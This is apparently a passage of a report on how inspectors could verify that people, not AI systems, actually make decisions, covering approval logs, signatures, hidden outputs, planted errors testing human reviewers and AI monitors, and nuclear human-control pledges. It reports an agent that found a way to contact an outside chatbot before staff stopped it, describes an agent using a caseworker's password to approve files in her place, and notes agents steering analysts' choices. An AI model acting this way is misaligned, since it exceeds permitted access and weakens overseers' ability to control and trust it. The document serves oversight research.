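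Leading a task doesn't mean making the decisions either. By definition, someone supervises all the work at AL4, but the 26 per cent doesn't show whether that person would have stopped a bad result. An average can also hide where the delegation happens. If ten lines of research have ten tasks each and Claude leads 26 of the 100, it could lead two or three in each line. It could also lead all 20 tasks in two lines and six elsewhere, so that nobody closely directs any step of those two lines. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each type of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

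An inspector could partly read other proposed measures from records. One is how much computing power agents may use for experiments without asking anyone. Another is the time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, then to a person's review, and finally to a fix.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. To track oversight, they recommend starting with how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what AI systems have permission to do. Reviewing how well past oversight worked would take companies the most effort but come closest to showing whether reviewers caught mistakes. The paper defines overseeing research as both understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. Logged approvals may show that someone exercised control without showing that they understood the process.

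Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations verify such measurements, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. A first attempt suggests that access won't resolve every question. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had more than one plausible interpretation even for people who had seen it. METR studied speed, not authority, but records of who approved what would probably be at least as ambiguous.

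### Ruling out review and proving it

Once premise 3 fails, the argument no longer shows that computing records can never help. Records still seem able to show only that no person reviewed a case, and only sometimes. They can't show that a person did, because an approval proves only that a person or a program clicked.

In an invented example, an inspector thinks there is an even chance that a caseworker reviewed a file, and the log shows an approval eight minutes after the recommendation appeared. Careful caseworkers take about that long 90 per cent of the time, and careless ones 30 per cent, because they leave files open. The delay is therefore three times as likely if the caseworker was careful, and the inspector's estimate that the file was reviewed rises to 75 per cent. Then the careless offices learn what she looks for and install a program that waits eight minutes before clicking. The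 delay becomes equally likely in both kinds of office, so her estimate returns to 50 per cent. But if the log shows an approval after one second, faked delays elsewhere don't make it any more likely that someone read a 2,000-word file in that second.

Even so, a one-second approval doesn't quite prove that nobody judged the case. In Nevada, the referee holds a hearing before the AI tool drafts a ruling, and a caseworker who studied a claim yesterday may need only a moment to agree with the recommendation. The volume calculation is stronger evidence here because $H$ includes the time staff spent on a case before they saw the output.

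The inspector can therefore rule out review only with records that cover every point at which a person could have looked at the case and stopped the result. Anthropic has no such records for its customers' agents, so its "no human" ratings can be correct about the transcripts and still miss a clerk who reviewed the case. A bank's log of an automatic transfer may come closer if it covers every step from the request to the money's arrival and nobody can reverse the payment.

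Records can also provide some positive evidence of judgement when people disagree with the output. A caseworker who tells the model, "He earns £900 a month, not £9,000; you misread the payslip", has checked something, provided she is right. If an office's messages correct nearly all the mistakes and reject few correct outputs, whoever sent them can tell good recommendations from bad ones. This evidence is much harder to fake than a delay, because a program that rejected files at random would catch very few mistakes. It is weak evidence about any single approval, but it suggests that the approvals came from someone who would have objected to a mistake.

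That "someone" could be a second AI model. A caseworker could give her password to an agent that reads each file, corrects the first model's errors and writes in her style. If the agent did this well, it would leave the same record as a good caseworker, and its detection rate might be higher than hers. Companies already use automated reviewers openly. Anthropic's online monitor checks every action on its main internal agent platform before the agent can take it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. If the log recorded each block only as "refused by reviewer", an inspector couldn't tell that no person was involved.

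Most organisations that falsify such records will probably want to exaggerate human review, because laws require it and customers ask for it. A record showing that nobody reviewed an output is therefore more believable, since it usually counts against the organisation that keeps it. But the Australian Taxation Office defeated Pintarich because no official had reached a conclusion about the interest he owed. An agency that wanted to get out of a promise in the same way would benefit from a log showing that no person had read the letter containing it.

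## Evidence that can show who decides

To show that a person judged a case, the inspector has to study the staff. Nearly every method of doing so requires help from the organisation she is inspecting, which may have reasons to want a particular answer.

### A list of decisions reserved for people

No one can check that people make the important decisions until someone has said which decisions those are. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to list the decisions they will never hand to AI agents, such as approving a large training run, deploying a model, weakening the oversight of agents and shutting agents down. A company would also have to describe every case in which an agent made one of these decisions anyway. Anthropic has said it is considering human approval for certain decisions, but it has not said which ones.

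A list of the decisions reserved for people turns the vague claim that people are in charge into one that an inspector could find to be false. If a benefits office reserves all refusals for people, for example, the inspector knows to check the files of refused claims. The list alone is not evidence of what staff do.

The organisation usually writes the list of decisions reserved for people, so it can leave out any it has already handed over to AI. It can also follow the list's wording but ignore its purpose. A company that reserves training runs above a certain size could still let agents start ten smaller ones, and an office that reserves refusals could still let a model choose whose claim to investigate. A regulator could prevent some of this by writing the list itself. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that an American government body for AI standards draw up a general list. Epoch AI's classification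 of AI research work includes decisions such as which experiment to run next, but it leaves out safety decisions, such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

### Signatures and staff records

Suppose the office gives each caseworker a small device that holds a secret digital key and works only with her fingerprint. Whenever she approves a recommendation, the device signs a message that names the file, the recommendation and the time. Anyone can check the signature, but producing it requires the device and her finger. If a caseworker gave her password to an AI agent, the agent could no longer approve files without her.

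The signature proves that she was there and which recommendation she approved, but not that she thought about it. Office B could collect 10,000 valid signatures without anyone thinking about the files. An office could also let one touch cover a batch of 50 files, much as Cigna's doctors signed refusals in batches. The inspector can insist on one touch per file, but that mainly slows down thoughtless approval.

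Signatures can do harm by making a caseworker look responsible for results she has no real power to change. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can create such an illusion of control.

Payrolls and rotas provide the staff hours for the volume calculation, which can rule out review but can't prove that it took place. An office can inflate those hours by counting managers as reviewers, but the inspector can check the payroll against tax records held by a different agency.

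Incident records are more informative than averages because an incident requires somebody to act. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's account of an agent that found a way to contact an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues regard such a delay as unintended delegation, since the agent can carry on until somebody stops it. However, OpenAI chose to publish this incident, and an organisation is less likely to volunteer one that nobody reviewed.

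### Judging before seeing the output

An office can have its software hide the model's recommendation on one file in twenty, chosen at random, until the caseworker has entered her own. Suppose, for illustration, that she agrees with 85 per cent of the hidden recommendations and 99 per cent of the visible ones. Because the selection is random, the two groups of files should be alike, and the 14-point gap is the effect of showing her the output. The gap measures how much she defers to the model, but it doesn't show whether she is wrong to do so.

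The hidden files also show whether she can do the work, if somebody checks her answers against the correct ones. Without that check, she could type anything. She could also run a file through another AI model in a second window, so the office has to control what else she can open on her computer.

People seem fairly reluctant to give up a view they have formed. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts could revise their ratings of teaching videos after seeing an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had falsified. They revised 17 per cent of their ratings when the AI was correct and 21 per cent when it was not.

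If the AI's output is hidden in one of every twenty files, 10,000 applications would include 500 such files. At eight minutes each, reviewing them would take about 67 hours, which the employer has to pay for. The main weakness of this test is that a caseworker knows which files have the output hidden, so she may study those carefully and click through the rest.

### Planting wrong outputs

A seeded error is a wrong output deliberately placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. The inspector puts a wrong recommendation into the ordinary queue, records what the caseworker does, and cancels any effect before a letter goes out. The two offices differ in whether their staff would have stopped a wrong output, and this method comes closest to testing that.

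Pistillo and colleagues propose two tests for AI companies. In the first, a company plants flaws across the work of its AI agents, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, and counts how many get past both the automated monitors and the people who back them up. In the second, it plants flawed proposals for the decisions on the reserved list and measures the share that staff override. A low share could mean that staff are approving proposals without properly checking them.

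Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has already planted failures in real records of agents' work to test automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors pass on to them. The testers Anthropic hired for its approval study stood in for its customers, not its own safety reviewers. The gap is real, though Apollo might get some of the work if such tests became compulsory.

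The report cites two precedents from American regulation. The Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and measures how often the screeners spot them. Clinical laboratories must process test samples alongside samples from real patients. The testers know the correct results for the test samples but the laboratories don't, and laboratories that fail face sanctions.

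Hidden tests and announced tests measure different things. An airport screener doesn't know which bag is the test, so her score reflects how carefully she normally looks. Laboratory staff generally know which samples are the test, because an outside programme sends them, so their results show what they can do when they try. A benefits office could run both kinds of test. If its caseworkers caught 18 of 20 errors in files marked as a test but none of the 20 hidden in their queue, that would show they can find errors but don't usually look for them. If they failed both tests, giving them more time per file wouldn't help much.

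### How many errors to plant

Let $d$ again be the detection rate. If the caseworkers treat each file separately, the chance that they miss all of $n$ planted errors is $(1-d)^n$. To find the highest detection rate that is still plausible after they miss 20 out of 20, the inspector sets this chance to 5 per cent:

$$(1-d)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad d = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139.$$

If an office misses all 20, we can be 95 per cent confident that its detection rate is below about 14 per cent. An office with a higher rate would catch at least one of them more than 19 times in 20.

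The two offices reported the same override rate over 10,000 files, but 20 planted errors are enough to tell them apart. Office A stops 95 per cent of wrong recommendations, so it should catch about 19 of the 20, and its chance of missing them all is negligible. Office B's caseworkers, who reject 2 per cent of files at random, would miss all 20 about two times in three.

Twenty errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. An office that catches 19 can claim a rate above about 78 per cent at the same confidence. If it catches ten, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent. An average also may not show who is checking, because ten catches could mean that every caseworker spots half the errors or that only half the caseworkers read their files.

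To rate 20 caseworkers separately, the inspector would need to add about 20 errors for each, or 400 in all. The model makes 200 real mistakes in 10,000 applications, so the caseworkers would see three times as many wrong recommendations as usual, and they might notice and start reading more carefully. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model reviewing another AI's drafts checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, and people may well do the same.

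The test is weakest for Pistillo and colleagues' reserved decisions, which people most want to keep in human hands, because it may include only a few proposals. A company may approve only a few very large training runs a year, and it can hardly mix 20 fake ones in with them. If a committee rejects all $n$ flawed proposals, its detection rate is above $0.05^{1/n}$, again at 95 per cent confidence. That lower bound is 55 per cent for five proposals and 5 per cent for one.

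The inspector still has to count how often staff reject correct outputs. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors, but also with 10 per cent of the AI's correct ratings.

Seeded errors also make the override rate $r$ useful. The detection rate can't be more than $r/e$, where $e$ is the model's error rate, so once the inspector knows $d$, she can put a limit on $e$:

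$$e \le \frac{r}{d}.$$

In Office A, $r$ is 2 per cent and $d$ is 95 per cent, so at most about 2.1 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. Since the caseworkers miss one wrong recommendation in twenty, at most 11 or so of the 10,000 claimants get a wrong result because of the model. With the more cautious figure of 78 per cent for $d$, that limit rises to about 55. In Office B, $r$ and $d$ are both 2 per cent, so the formula only limits the model's error rate to at most 100 per cent.

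### What can go wrong with the test

This test assumes that caseworkers would catch real errors as often as planted ones, but the share they catch depends heavily on which errors the inspector plants. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29 per cent of the planted ratings that were off by two points and 55 per cent of those off by four. An organisation that chooses its own errors will be tempted to plant large ones, because they are caught more often.

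Missing information may be harder to notice than wrong information. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI reviewers check the papers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Seven errors were missed by every reviewer, and in all seven Litvak had deleted something from a paper. A caseworker might have the same difficulty with a recommendation that never mentions a claimant's disability, because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Litvak adds that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers.

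A planted error also has to be a real error. In *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw two versions of an experiment's design side by side, one with a planted flaw, and chose the sounder one. The researchers then revealed the flaw, and the reviewers judged whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. Experienced caseworkers from another office could check the errors planted in the inspector's recommendations in the same way before she uses them.

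People behave differently when they suspect a test. Pistillo and colleagues think that tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, which makes a bad score more convincing than a good one. If the inspector comes for one week, the office can prepare by bringing in its best staff and halving everyone's workload. She gets a better test by planting a few errors at random throughout the year. But caseworkers who never know when the next error is coming may read every file, and the test will then have made Office B more like Office A.

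The office can also cheat by running the model again on the same file. If the recommendation on the screen differs from the new one, somebody planted it. Or the technician who inserts the errors could warn the staff.

She could avoid both problems by looking for real mistakes. Independent experts would check a random sample of finished files for wrong recommendations and see which of them the caseworkers had stopped. With an error rate of 2 per cent, the experts would have to read about 1,000 files to find 20 wrong recommendations, which would take some 130 hours. With a better model that was wrong only once in a thousand applications, they would have to read about 20,000, so the inspector needs planted errors most when the model is rarely wrong.

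Planting errors in real decisions can hurt people. If both the caseworker and the person meant to cancel a wrong refusal miss it, a claimant loses her income because of a test. Even a refusal cancelled in time may delay her payment. The inspector could invent claimants instead, but a caseworker who phones one of them or looks for a tax record will soon find out. If an AI company planted a flaw in code and it reached customers, the company would have created a security hole.

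Seeded errors also can't reveal influence over choices with no wrong answer. Anthropic's agents steered analysts toward one of two defensible methods, so there was no mistake to catch. To test for influence here, an inspector would have to repeat the experiment, randomly choosing which option the AI recommends and measuring how often the staff follow it.

### Asking the staff and working alongside them

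Interviews can uncover things that no file contains, such as a manager's remark that everyone should "just approve" the AI's recommendations. The inspector should ask about events, because people are poor judges of how much they rely on AI. "Which recommendation did you last reject, and what happened afterwards?" is a better question than "Do you use your own judgement?" If a caseworker can't remember rejecting any, or remembers that her supervisor was angry when she did, that is evidence about who decides. The inspector should also interview the managers, since one of them may have made the rule that the caseworkers follow.

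The employer can spoil an inspector's interviews with staff by choosing whom she meets, coaching them or sitting in. Protected reporting avoids the employer. It needs a law that stops firms from punishing staff who report, an outside body that will listen, and one employee who is willing to talk. ProPublica's account of Cigna relied on former doctors and internal documents, and didn't depend on the company's consent. But a lack of reports proves little, since staff who have never read the files may see nothing odd to report. A single report may also come from someone with a grievance, so the inspector might use it mainly to decide where to plant test errors.

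Outside evaluators who work inside the organisation could combine all of these methods. They could choose the files, hide the recommendations, plant the errors and talk to people over lunch. They would form what Gaube and colleagues call a compliance layer above the staff who review single outputs. But they would see only what the organisation lets them see. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company redacted much of the evidence, and Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. Pistillo and colleagues doubt that voluntary arrangements will be enough in the long run. Evaluators who hope to be invited back may also soften their criticism, which is a reason to give them a legal right of access.

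### The promise to keep nuclear decisions human

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. According to Diyalog Gazetesi's *Tarihi adım*, the White House said both leaders had stressed the need for human control over that decision, and China's foreign ministry issued a similar statement. The agreement reserves only that decision for people, and neither government gave the other a way to check whether it was complying.

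Later statements haven't added one. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling for exclusive human control over nuclear command systems. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, which draws on the South China Morning Post, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported it.

In November 2026 Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had reached an understanding on military AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On the same trip, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration.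 Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but doesn't mention AI. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Bessent's wording is also weaker than the 2024 wording. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Taken literally, this means that the AI makes the decision and a human is involved, as in Office B. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, but an officer who approved every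 strike a machine proposed might satisfy that too. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports his concern that, without one, the two countries could use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.

If a government allowed it, inspectors could check part of a promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches by examining the equipment. Pravda.Ru describes proposals to physically isolate launch systems from networks that run AI and to require two people with mechanical keys. Finding no connection through which software could launch a missile by itself would show that a person has to act, but not that the person judges the situation, since an officer may turn the key because he is following an instruction on a screen.

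An American president who orders a nuclear strike proves his identity with a code, which works like a signed approval. The code shows that he gave the order, but not how much he relied on an AI system's warning of an attack. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with two former US officials who worked on nuclear policy, treats the 2024 agreement as only a starting point and then covers how AI is beginning to enter early-warning and command systems.

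Planting a false warning in a working system would be extremely dangerous. In November 1979, exercise data got into the computers of the North American air defence command, which then showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off before officers established that the attack wasn't real. A government can, and probably should, test its commanders on a simulator instead, but it has a strong reason to keep the results from its rivals. An enemy that knew which false warnings its officers believe would know how to deceive them. So even a government that was keeping its promise would want to refuse this inspection.

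Foreign inspectors have little existing access to expand. New START, the last treaty that allowed American and Russian inspectors to visit each other's nuclear bases, expired in February 2026, and China was never part of it. The treaty's inspectors counted warheads and missiles and had no reason to ask how officers made decisions.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Most of what outsiders know about the system came from people who had worked on it, and former officers described it publicly only after the Soviet Union collapsed. By their accounts, a few duty officers in a bunker would have carried out the last step. Whether those officers would have decided anything depends on what their orders said and whether they would have followed them.
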